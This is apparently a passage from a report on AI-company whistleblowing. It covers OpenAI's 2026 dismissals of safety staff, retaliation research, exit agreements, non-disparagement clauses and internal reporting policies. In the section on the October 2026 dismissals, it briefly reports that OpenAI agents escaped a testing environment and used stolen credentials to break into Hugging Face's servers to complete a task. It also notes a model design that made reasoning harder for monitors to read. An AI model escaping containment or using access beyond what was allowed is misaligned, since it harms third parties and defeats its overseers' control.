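Ryan Beiermeister's case offers even less evidence. As OpenAI's vice president for product policy, she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. Her worries reportedly included harm to users and whether the company could keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, gives the company's reason as sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI also said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

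The alleged misconduct is unrelated to confidential information or to her objection to adult mode, which in principle makes the reason for her firing easier to test. A court would ask when the colleague complained, whom the company interviewed, and how it had treated other executives after similar findings. The public record doesn't answer these questions. It shows only that she objected, that OpenAI fired her, and that she disputes the reason. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence, because it could hardly publish the details without exposing the person who complained. The complaint may also have been sincere, and OpenAI may have acted on it more readily because she had become inconvenient. Under a contributing-factor standard, that could be enough for her to win.

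### The three OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff on or about 1 October 2026. This dispute has produced far more public evidence than the earlier ones, but it is still unclear why they were dismissed.

The dispute began with a breach that OpenAI revealed in July. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate, and that METR published its report in late August. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the roles of the three people OpenAI later dismissed. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had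 worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that the design of OpenAI's Astra model improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. This matters for safety because researchers often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something harmful. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Free Press Journal, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company's security team called the three into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team reportedly found chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company, in which someone had switched on disappearing messages.

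#### What each side says

OpenAI's public explanation has been brief. When the news broke, the company said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) carried the same explanation that day. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) noted reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. In a longer statement on 9 October, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

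A spokesperson also told TechCrunch that there had been a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI didn't answer directly when the site asked which policies the three had broken. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their contributions to safety and said the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) summarises both.

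The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They said that Balesni, who was working to keep AI systems open to monitoring, checked with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They also said that the company was still writing its policies "in real time" while dealing with the Hugging Face breach.

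Each of them gave a different account of why they were fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, and the IT department hadn't acted on her request to remove it. She said she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI fired them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

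#### How far the evidence goes

The timing is consistent with both retaliation and a leak investigation. All three posted about safety concerns or called for slower AI development in September, and they lost their jobs within weeks. But the article about Astra also appeared that month, and a company that believed someone had leaked its model design would have started looking for the source around then, regardless of what its staff had posted.

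The reasons OpenAI gave for the dismissals look worse for the company. A court would notice that it gave Korbak his reason orally, that Wang heard a different one, and that the public heard a general phrase that could cover both. Lawyers often present this as a sign of pretext. But there may be an innocent explanation. The three people OpenAI dismissed did different jobs, and an investigation may well have found a different violation by each. The company may also have withheld the details to protect the secrets it says they mishandled.

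Because the messages were set to disappear, OpenAI and the researchers may never be able to prove whether they contained anything confidential, unless Greenblatt or the researchers kept copies or OpenAI has other evidence. People who work on security often use this setting by habit, but someone passing on secrets would also use it.

Evidence of how OpenAI treated comparable staff would be especially helpful here. According to the letter, board members and executives supported Balesni's work with other companies. If colleagues shared similar material under the same loose rules and kept their jobs, the "clear policies" would start to look like a pretext. The company's account would be much more believable if it had warned or dismissed others for doing so. Neither side has published any such evidence.

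If Korbak is right about what OpenAI told him, the company doesn't dispute that it fired him over his contact with METR, an outside evaluator. The disagreement is then over whether that contact was a proper way to raise safety issues or a breach of confidentiality. Settling it would require examining what he told METR and deciding whether he was entitled to say it. Better evidence about the managers' motives wouldn't resolve that question.

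On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Sam Altman in a letter to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and said OpenAI had fired them "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group". The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. If that's true, the lawmakers are defending them for something they didn't do, and a retaliation claim would have to be based on what they argued inside the company or posted in public.

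The lawmakers asked sensible questions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that their letter contained eleven sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this was a firing offence, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Unlike a subpoena, a letter from members of Congress can't compel an answer. No court had ruled on the dismissals by early December.

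OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety and had spoken publicly about it. The company accused them of mishandling information, and they deny it. It is still unclear whether any of them broke a policy, or whether OpenAI would have fired a less outspoken employee for the same thing.

Their former colleagues have to decide how to behave without knowing either. Wang said the message to them was that they "could be next, without being told why". This kind of fear depends on what people believe about a firing, so a company that dismisses someone for a good reason but won't explain it may silence as many people as one that retaliates.

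### How often employers retaliate in other industries

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often AI companies retaliate, because too few cases are known and most are disputed. Studies of other industries give rates, but these depend heavily on how the researchers found their whistleblowers.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each, reading interviews and news reports. They found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation and 43–57% suffered career harm. Four people, or 13%, received death threats. Only 13% had tried to report anonymously.

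The ranges come from gaps in the sources. At least 17 of the 30 (57%) suffered retaliation, and the number would be 20 (67%) if every unclear case also involved it. The ranges don't include the uncertainty of a small sample. Even if the lists represented whistleblowers perfectly, a standard calculation for a sample of 30 would put the true rate of retaliation between about 40% and 80%, and the rate of death threats between roughly 5% and 30%.

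Retaliation in these cases took different forms, most commonly harassment (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Whistleblowing helped the careers of 17–30% of the whistleblowers and made little or no difference for another 23–40%. The dismissed AI researchers' careers have gone fairly well. Gebru founded a research institute, Mitchell went to work for Hugging Face and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. But well-known people have options that a junior tester wouldn't.

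The choice of cases matters more than the size of the sample. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they studied only famous whistleblowers whose reports had some effect. Suppose that 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and their employers retaliate against 200 of them, a true rate of 20%. Journalists like stories about people who suffered for telling the truth, so suppose that one in ten of those 200 becomes well known, but only one in a hundred of the other 800. A list of famous whistleblowers would then contain 20 people who suffered retaliation and 8 who did not, a rate of 71%.

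Choosing successful cases can make the figure too low. If an employer quickly discredits an employee, her report may have no effect, and she then never gets onto a list. Silence agreements could also keep whistleblowers off the lists. The effect of fame is probably larger, which would make 57–67% too high for whistleblowers in general, but nobody has measured either effect.

The figure for anonymity is almost certainly misleading. Whistleblowers who stay anonymous rarely become famous, and the researchers attribute much of the low number to their sample. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and the public will never learn who sent most of them. In the sample, all four people who sought anonymity got it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Both had leaked government secrets, and the state pursues such leaks far harder than a company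 can.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed each one. Employees had exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the SEC had. In health care, where employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, they had exposed about 41%, against 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names were known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly as a result of blowing the whistle.

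The 82% is higher than the rate for famous whistleblowers, although these economists did not pick people for their fame. They could still study only frauds that had come to light, and their figure leaves out everyone who stayed anonymous, who would have been harder to punish. It also relies on employees' allegations, and some employees may have been wrong about why they lost their jobs. Beri and Baker's study has a milder form of this problem because it relied on news reports and interviews, preferably with the whistleblower, and a journalist's account of why a company fired someone is not a court finding.

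Surveys of ordinary workers don't depend on famous cases. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed the federal workforce in 2010. Of those who had reported wrongdoing and thought others had identified them as the source, about a third said they had faced threats or reprisals. In the private sector, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that 21% of American workers who reported misconduct in 2013 said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 79% in 2020. Employers can't have become almost four times as likely to retaliate in seven years, so part of the rise must come from how the survey was run or how workers understood the question. Workers in surveys also decide for themselves whether their treatment was retaliation, usually without seeing any of the evidence a court would want.

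For a researcher at an AI company who is considering an internal report, a third seems a more sensible rough guess at the risk of retaliation than two thirds. The risk is probably greater if she goes outside the company. These rates count only people who spoke up, so they don't measure how afraid the rest of the staff are. If employees are good at predicting retaliation, those in most danger will keep quiet, and the rate among those who speak up could be low even at a company where almost nobody dares to.

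The AI cases that reach the newspapers are a selected sample, as are the cases of the famous whistleblowers. Hardly anyone outside Google or OpenAI would know if a researcher there objected to a test last year, persuaded her manager and kept her job, or if she lost her job and signed an agreement to say nothing about it.

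## Contracts that keep departing staff silent

Two different contract terms may restrict what people can say after leaving an AI company. A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, covers only the company's non-public information, whereas a non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company even if they rely only on public facts.

A departing researcher who has signed only a confidentiality agreement may not tell a reporter "the next model scored 71% on our biology test", even if she means it as praise. But she may say "OpenAI was wrong to put advertising in ChatGPT", because the advertising is public knowledge. If she has signed only a non-disparagement clause, she may give the reporter the score but may not criticize the advertising.

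### What confidentiality is for

A competitor who learned how a leading company trains its models could save months of work. Patents offer limited protection because applicants have to disclose their inventions publicly, and copyright doesn't protect methods. AI companies therefore rely heavily on trade secret law, which protects information only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that let its staff talk freely could lose that protection, so new employees almost always sign a confidentiality agreement. According to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers see companies turning to trade secret suits against competitors and former employees.

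Confidentiality agreements usually cover all non-public information, so a decision to skip a safety test is as confidential as a training method. *A Right to Warn* objects to this breadth, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discusses the complaint. Since 2016, American law has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. This doesn't help a researcher who wants to talk to a newspaper, or whose employer has broken no law.

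Non-disparagement clauses are harder to justify, because they protect no secrets. Employees usually encounter them when they leave. *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* (Shen, 2024), by an employment lawyer, describes the standard agreement, in which the employee promises never to say anything negative about the company in exchange for money. Sometimes the company makes the same promise about the employee. An employer can reasonably say that it is paying to end a dispute and doesn't want to read about it in the press. That argument works well enough when a bank and a manager disagree over a bonus. But when the dispute is about whether a product endangers the public, other people have an interest in hearing about it, and they had no say in the agreement.

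### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had been getting departing staff to promise silence without paying them anything new in return. Her first article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), appeared on 17 May, and a second, with leaked documents, followed five days later.

OpenAI told departing employees in a separation letter that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested shares, which it called units. A general release of claims is a promise not to sue the employer over anything that has happened so far, such as unpaid wages or discrimination. Employers often ask for one, usually in return for severance pay, so the letter might not have alarmed employees.

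The release that OpenAI then sent also required the employee to promise not to criticise the company for the rest of her life, and to keep the agreement itself secret. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's finding that even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach.

The secrecy term made the promise far more effective. When a safety researcher leaves and says nothing bad about her employer, people tend to assume that she had no serious complaint. They would not assume this if they knew she had promised not to criticise it. Secrecy also kept the terms from current staff, who might otherwise have objected while they still had some bargaining power. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the agreements stopped hundreds of former employees from criticising the company, and says that many current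 employees did not know about them. It adds that signers took on unlimited personal liability, so they could have owed OpenAI more than their shares were worth.

Departing staff also had little time to decide. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the offer expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when people asked for longer. California requires employers to allow at least five business days to consult a lawyer about many such agreements, so a week may well have been legal. But the documents were long, potentially millions of dollars were at stake, and federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider giving up an age discrimination claim.

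OpenAI pressured departing employees who hesitated to sign. A representative wrote to one that refusing could affect their equity. After another hired a lawyer, the company stopped mentioning cancellation of equity and warned instead that people who didn't sign could not take part in future share sales. Being excluded from those sales is nearly as bad as losing the equity, because someone might hold valuable shares for years without being able to sell them.

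The California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that the threat to vested equity was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. A contract normally requires each side to give something, but OpenAI was offering people what they had already earned. OpenAI could have replied that the units had always carried this condition, because the founding documents of the company that held them gave it wide powers over former employees' equity. Nobody appears to have tested either argument in court. Most people signed. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left on good terms about a year earlier, said he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", according to The Decoder.

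### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He estimated that the vested equity he was risking, nearly $2 million, made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it got close to AGI.

His refusal also helped make the agreements public. People who had signed risked losing their shares if they mentioned the terms, so only the few former employees who had refused to sign could discuss them openly.

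Kokotajlo kept his equity. He confirmed this in May 2024, after the articles had appeared and OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's. But he made his decision before that promise, when OpenAI claimed in its papers that it could take the shares. At the time, he wrote about the shares as money he had given up.

He still had to obey the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. He could say that he no longer trusted the leadership, but he couldn't publish the internal documents or test results that might have persuaded a sceptic. A researcher who signs no exit agreement can usually give her opinion too, but she is much less free to share the evidence for it.

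### What OpenAI's executives knew

Sam Altman apologised the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the exit papers should not have contained the provision, and that he had not known about it. Even if OpenAI never took back any equity, the threat may still have worked, because a company doesn't have to carry out a threat if nearly everyone gives in to it.

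Piper's second article cast doubt on Altman's claim that he hadn't known. Business Insider notes that the leaked papers included incorporation documents Altman had signed on 10 April 2023, a year before Kokotajlo left. Those documents gave the company power to take back former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. The blogger Hasnain quotes a leaked message in which Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

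Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know. His signature alone doesn't prove it, since chief executives sign many long legal documents without reading them closely. Kwon's signature is more awkward for the company, because the letter set out the condition in plain language. The emails to departing staff also show that some OpenAI staff knew the policy well enough to use it. The documents don't show whether any of these people discussed it with Altman.

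In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, attached a three-page declaration calling Altman a person of low integrity who had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the policy and how involved he was in it (Fortune, 2025). Markov's declaration deserves more weight than an anonymous remark, because he had worked at OpenAI and a deliberate lie in a court filing can have serious consequences. But by then he was working for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and his declaration deserves less weight than an email to Altman about the policy would.

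#### The release of former staff

Altman at first invited any worried former employee to contact him. thezvi complained that this was the only fix offered. Using it would have required people who feared the company to identify themselves to its chief executive.

Within a week, OpenAI also emailed former employees to release them from their non-disparagement obligations, told them that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Any senior people who had negotiated such terms would still have had to keep quiet.

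Outsiders could not easily tell whether every former employee had received the email. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* borrowed an idea from internet companies that feared secret government demands for their customers' data. Such a company posts a notice that it has never received a secret demand and removes the notice if one arrives, so readers can infer the demand without the company disclosing it. Similarly, a former OpenAI employee can state publicly that she is free to criticise the company, and if she won't, people may suspect that she isn't. The method is unreliable because some people don't want the attention. The post counted few public confirmations soon after the release, which could mean that OpenAI had left people out or that most former employees preferred not to speak publicly.

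### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that a group of OpenAI whistleblowers had complained about the company's contracts to the SEC. The group had also written to its chair, Gary Gensler, and the office of Senator Chuck Grassley gave the letter to the newspaper. It made three main allegations about OpenAI's agreements with its staff:

- The non-disparagement terms had no exception for reports to the SEC.
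- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to give up their right to whistleblower awards, which are worth 10–30% of what the SEC collects in a successful case where the penalties exceed $1 million.

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. The rule forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

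The SEC can find a breach of this rule even if the contract never stopped anyone from reporting. In its first such case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interviews without the legal department's approval. The SEC said it knew of no one the warning had deterred. The rule also covers private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy firm that paid $225,000 in 2023 over separation agreements that made departing employees waive whistleblower awards. The hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid $10 million the same month. It had required some departing employees to declare that they had filed no complaint with any government agency before they could receive pay they had already deferred, much like what former OpenAI employees described.

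OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and pointed out that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. As far as is publicly known, the SEC has neither fined OpenAI nor reached a settlement with it over the complaint. The SEC rarely discusses its investigations, so the lack of any known action could mean that it found nothing wrong, decided OpenAI had fixed the problem, or had other priorities.

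If the allegations were accurate, the earlier cases suggest that the complaint was strong. But even complete success would have done little for a safety researcher, because Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law. She could have told the SEC that OpenAI was misleading its investors about safety, as Frances Haugen did about Facebook, but she would have gained no right to tell a journalist that a model was dangerous.

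### Anthropic's severance terms

In mid-2024 a critic outside Anthropic claimed, citing private information, that the company had also offered departing staff money for a promise not to criticise it, and had asked them to keep the promise secret. One of Anthropic's co-founders soon replied publicly that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic now thought these terms conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June.

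The co-founder also said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. An employee there could therefore turn down severance pay and leave with everything she already owned, while Kokotajlo had to risk most of his family's wealth at OpenAI to stay free to speak. This difference matters less to the public than to the employee, because the public would not hear from a researcher who signed either kind of agreement and would not know why.

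OpenAI's emails ended the obligation for those who received them, whereas Anthropic allowed everyone to reveal that they had signed and promised not to enforce the clause against people who raised concerns about safety at the company. A former employee who wanted to criticise a military contract would have had to guess whether that counted as a safety concern. In October 2024 Anthropic added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, that any non-disparagement clause it offers must leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. This is firmer than a co-founder's comment on a forum, though Anthropic can amend the policy.

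### The dispute at Google DeepMind

In October 2026 it emerged that Google DeepMind had not given up lifelong bans on criticism, though many people had assumed after 2024 that the leading AI companies had. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had joined in May 2023 and worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She objected to Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with Israel, and then to the contract Google signed with the Pentagon in April 2026. She and more than 600 colleagues unsuccessfully petitioned the chief executive against the Pentagon contract. She resigned on 20 October, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

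Liguori then told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life and that she was going to do it anyway. She told Breese that she had always been ready to lose her job, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

Other British employees looked at their own contracts and found similar terms. Many had agreed to the clause as a condition of getting the job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). OpenAI, by contrast, sought the promise when employees left. A new recruit has little reason to argue about a term that will matter only if she falls out with an employer she is keen to join, and she may have forgotten it by then. Dozens of Google employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some brought up George Orwell's *1984*.

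Google made a partial concession in early November, when an executive told UK staff that the company does not enforce the ban against people who have left. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google had also recently rewritten its contracts for new recruits so that the ban ends when they leave. Employees want Google to remove the old wording from existing contracts too. They argue, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), that an executive's assurance still leaves them unsure what they can safely say. Google has not disclosed how many people have the lifetime clause. Its spokesperson said that staff can raise safety concerns through internal channels.

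They are right that Google's assurance is weaker than a change of contract. A later executive might take a different view of it, and a former employee who relied on it might have to argue in court about what Google had promised and to whom. But it still offers some protection, because Google made the promise to its staff and newspapers reported it, so suing a former engineer would now be embarrassing as well as legally doubtful.

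The concession does not help people who still work there. Under both the old contracts and the new ones, a DeepMind researcher in London who wants to criticise Google in public has to resign first, and may then find it hard to get work elsewhere. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes terms that kept some leavers out of the industry for up to a year. Google defended those terms as standard. A researcher facing such a wait may not want to spend it in a dispute with Google.

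### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's public position has not changed since 2024, when it dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. The conduct of former staff since then is consistent with that position. Zoë Hitzig criticised the company in a newspaper as she resigned in February 2026, and the three safety staff dismissed in October publicly disputed its account of them. These cases are only suggestive, because anyone who refuses to sign an exit agreement is equally free to speak.

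Meta has shown that a company may enforce such a promise. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, accepted a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause in 2017. When she published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025, Meta went to an arbitrator, a private judge used instead of a court, who ordered her to stop promoting the book. A British member of parliament later said that she faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The order didn't bind the publisher, and the book sold very well, but Meta did keep her from discussing it. She wasn't an AI researcher and her agreement is old, so her case is better evidence of how Meta will use such a clause than of what its AI staff sign now.

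xAI's risk management framework, published in August 2025, refers to protection for employees who report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. That is much narrower than permission to criticise the company, and it doesn't settle what an engineer may say to the public after leaving.

### Why an unenforceable clause still silences people

A DeepMind employee said that even if Google couldn't enforce the lifetime clause, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Such a clause can intimidate people whether or not Google intended it to.

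Part of the explanation is that even winning a lawsuit is expensive. Imagine a former employee in California who wants to publish an essay that breaks a non-disparagement clause. She thinks there is a 10% chance the company will sue. Defending herself would cost $400,000 even if she won, because each side in an American court normally pays its own lawyers. The clause is probably void, so she would have a 90% chance of winning. If she lost, she would owe another $500,000.

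Her expected legal costs are 10% of $400,000, or $40,000. Her expected damages are 1% of $500,000, or $5,000, because the company would have to sue and then win. A law that made the clause certainly void would save her only the $5,000, unless it also made the company less likely to sue. Because the benefits of her essay go mostly to other people, she might sensibly keep quiet even if she thought publishing it would do far more than $45,000 worth of good.

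In England the loser normally pays much of the winner's legal costs. This helps someone who is sure to win, but few people can be sure, and it makes losing more expensive. Britain's legal protection for whistleblowers continues after they leave, and an employer can't use a contract to take it away. But it doesn't cover all criticism. Liguori's claim that Google was complicit in genocide mixes facts, law and moral judgement, and a lawyer could probably tell her only that parts of it might be protected.

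People also obey clauses that courts won't enforce. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Evan Starr, J. J. Prescott and Norman Bishara used a survey of about 11,500 American workers to study noncompete agreements, which forbid people to join a competitor. Workers with these agreements were less likely to move to competitors, even in states whose courts don't enforce them. Workers in those states often gave the agreement as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer, and those who thought a lawsuit was likely were more inclined to turn one down. The survey can't fully separate the effect of the contract from other differences between the workers, and taking a new job isn't the same as criticising an old employer. If anything, though, the effect would probably be stronger for criticism, which doesn't bring a salary that might make the legal risk worthwhile.

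In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), Liguori said that the limits people perceive differ from the real ones, and she encouraged others to speak. Her experience supports this, because she broke the clause openly and Google promised within weeks not to enforce it against departing staff. But she couldn't have known in advance that Google would do so. She was also getting a lot of press attention, and a lawsuit would have brought her more. A junior engineer with a blog might worry that nobody would notice if the company sued.

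A company that controls the sale of its shares doesn't need to sue to punish a former employee for speaking out. Suppose the former employee in California also holds $1 million in vested shares, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will respond to her essay by keeping her out of share sales for several years. If the delay would cost her half of the shares' value, that adds $25,000 to her expected loss. She would also find it hard to prove why the company had left her out. OpenAI reportedly used to cap former employees at $2 million per sale, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. In June 2024, after this became public, it said it would treat both groups alike. A company that ends a non-disparagement agreement still has this kind of power for as long as the former employee needs its permission to sell.

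## Internal channels and why staff distrust them

During the 2026 dispute over Google DeepMind's British contracts, a Google spokesperson said that staff could raise safety concerns through internal channels. Other AI companies say much the same. How useful these channels are depends on who receives a report and what that person must do about it.

### What a channel needs

Suppose a researcher believes the head of her division hid a bad test result so a launch could go ahead. The person who receives her report should not work for him. She needs to be able to report anonymously, in case the recipient tells him anyway. The recipient should be required to investigate, because otherwise they can file the report away and do nothing. She needs an answer, since without one she can't tell whether the company has fixed the problem or ignored it, and she might go to a newspaper about a danger that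 no longer exists. Finally, she needs somewhere else to take the concern if the recipient gets it wrong or takes too long.

Anonymity is hard to provide on a small safety team. A company can use software that hides who sent a message, but if the message describes a biology test that only four people have seen, the sender is one of those four. The investigator will probably ask follow-up questions, and each answer may narrow the group further.

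Internal channels can also be too slow. A promise to reply within a month doesn't help a researcher who objects to a launch two weeks away. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI disputed this description, but if testing takes days, even a prompt investigation may finish after the launch.

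### What the companies promise

In October 2024, a few months after the scandal over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. The current version (OpenAI, 2026) is 13 pages long, up from three. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), four of six major AI companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had still published nothing or only fragments of their policies.

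AIWI had been pressing AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies since July 2025, in a campaign with more than 35 signatories. It argued that the policies contain no trade secrets and that outsiders can't judge whether a reporting channel is safe without reading its rules. One company, which The Information did not name, replied with a cease-and-desist letter.

Google DeepMind said its whistleblowing policy was public and gave a link to Google's code of conduct when it answered a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). It added that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. Outsiders can't read those internal policies.

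Microsoft did not take part in the survey. Under its *How to report a concern*, staff can approach any manager, human resources, finance or the legal department, or use an online portal. In November 2025 the company added a section to the portal for suspected breaches of its rules on developing and deploying technology, according to Neowin's *Microsoft now lets employees raise concerns anonymously*. Microsoft says reports made through the portal go to a central team.

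| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can read | Full policy | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Google's general code of conduct | General rules and the reporting portal |
| Who receives reports | Compliance team, among others | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Several recipients, including a board member or committee | Central team |
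| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to investigate | Investigates misconduct but only reviews safety concerns | Says it can investigate senior managers without approval | Says it can investigate senior managers without approval | Says it will review and resolve concerns |
| Answer to the reporter | Misconduct: aims to acknowledge in 2 business days and update within 30 days. Safety: notice when the review ends | Gave no deadlines in the survey | Says it acknowledges in 7 days, updates in 30 and decides in 90 | Reporter can check the status online |
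| Route onward | Compliance may go to a board committee; staff may go to the authorities | Says it protects reports to outsiders | Says staff may go higher, or to regulators, if it misses deadlines | Other managers and departments |

Google DeepMind makes the strongest promises about deadlines, but employees have to base their trust in them on documents that outsiders can't check. OpenAI's policy is the easiest to criticise because its full text is public. AIWI made this point when it reviewed the 2024 version, and thought other companies' systems were unlikely to be stronger.

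#### Misconduct and safety concerns at OpenAI

OpenAI's policy handles reports of misconduct more formally than safety concerns. If a report alleges a dishonest expense claim, for example, investigators gather documents, interview people and decide whether someone broke a rule. A concern that a model is dangerous goes to the Compliance team, which consults experts and may pass it to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. The policy says that this is not a formal investigation. The process is meant to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.

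OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this. Many safety concerns are disagreements about evidence, and a compliance officer can't settle whether a biology test was hard enough. Checking that the decision-makers saw the test result may be the most useful thing the officer can do. But if a researcher thinks the right people saw everything and still made a reckless decision, the review will only confirm that they followed the procedure. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no way for employees to appeal or to take a concern straight to the board's safety committee. If the researcher can show that someone intentionally broke a safety policy, her concern is treated as a report of misconduct and should be investigated.

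AIWI still called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's, and judged that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the 2024 version's heavy reliance on the legal department, because the same lawyers would defend the company if a whistleblower sued. The new version gives the central role to Compliance, but AIWI could not tell how independent that team is of the lawyers and executives.

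An employee may also be afraid of the people who would investigate her report. An accompanying statement from OpenAI (2026) lists the security team among those who handle reports of legal or policy violations. The same team also looks for leaks, and in September 2026 it questioned the three safety staff whom the company then dismissed. A researcher who hands over documents to support a concern may wonder whether someone will ask how she got them.

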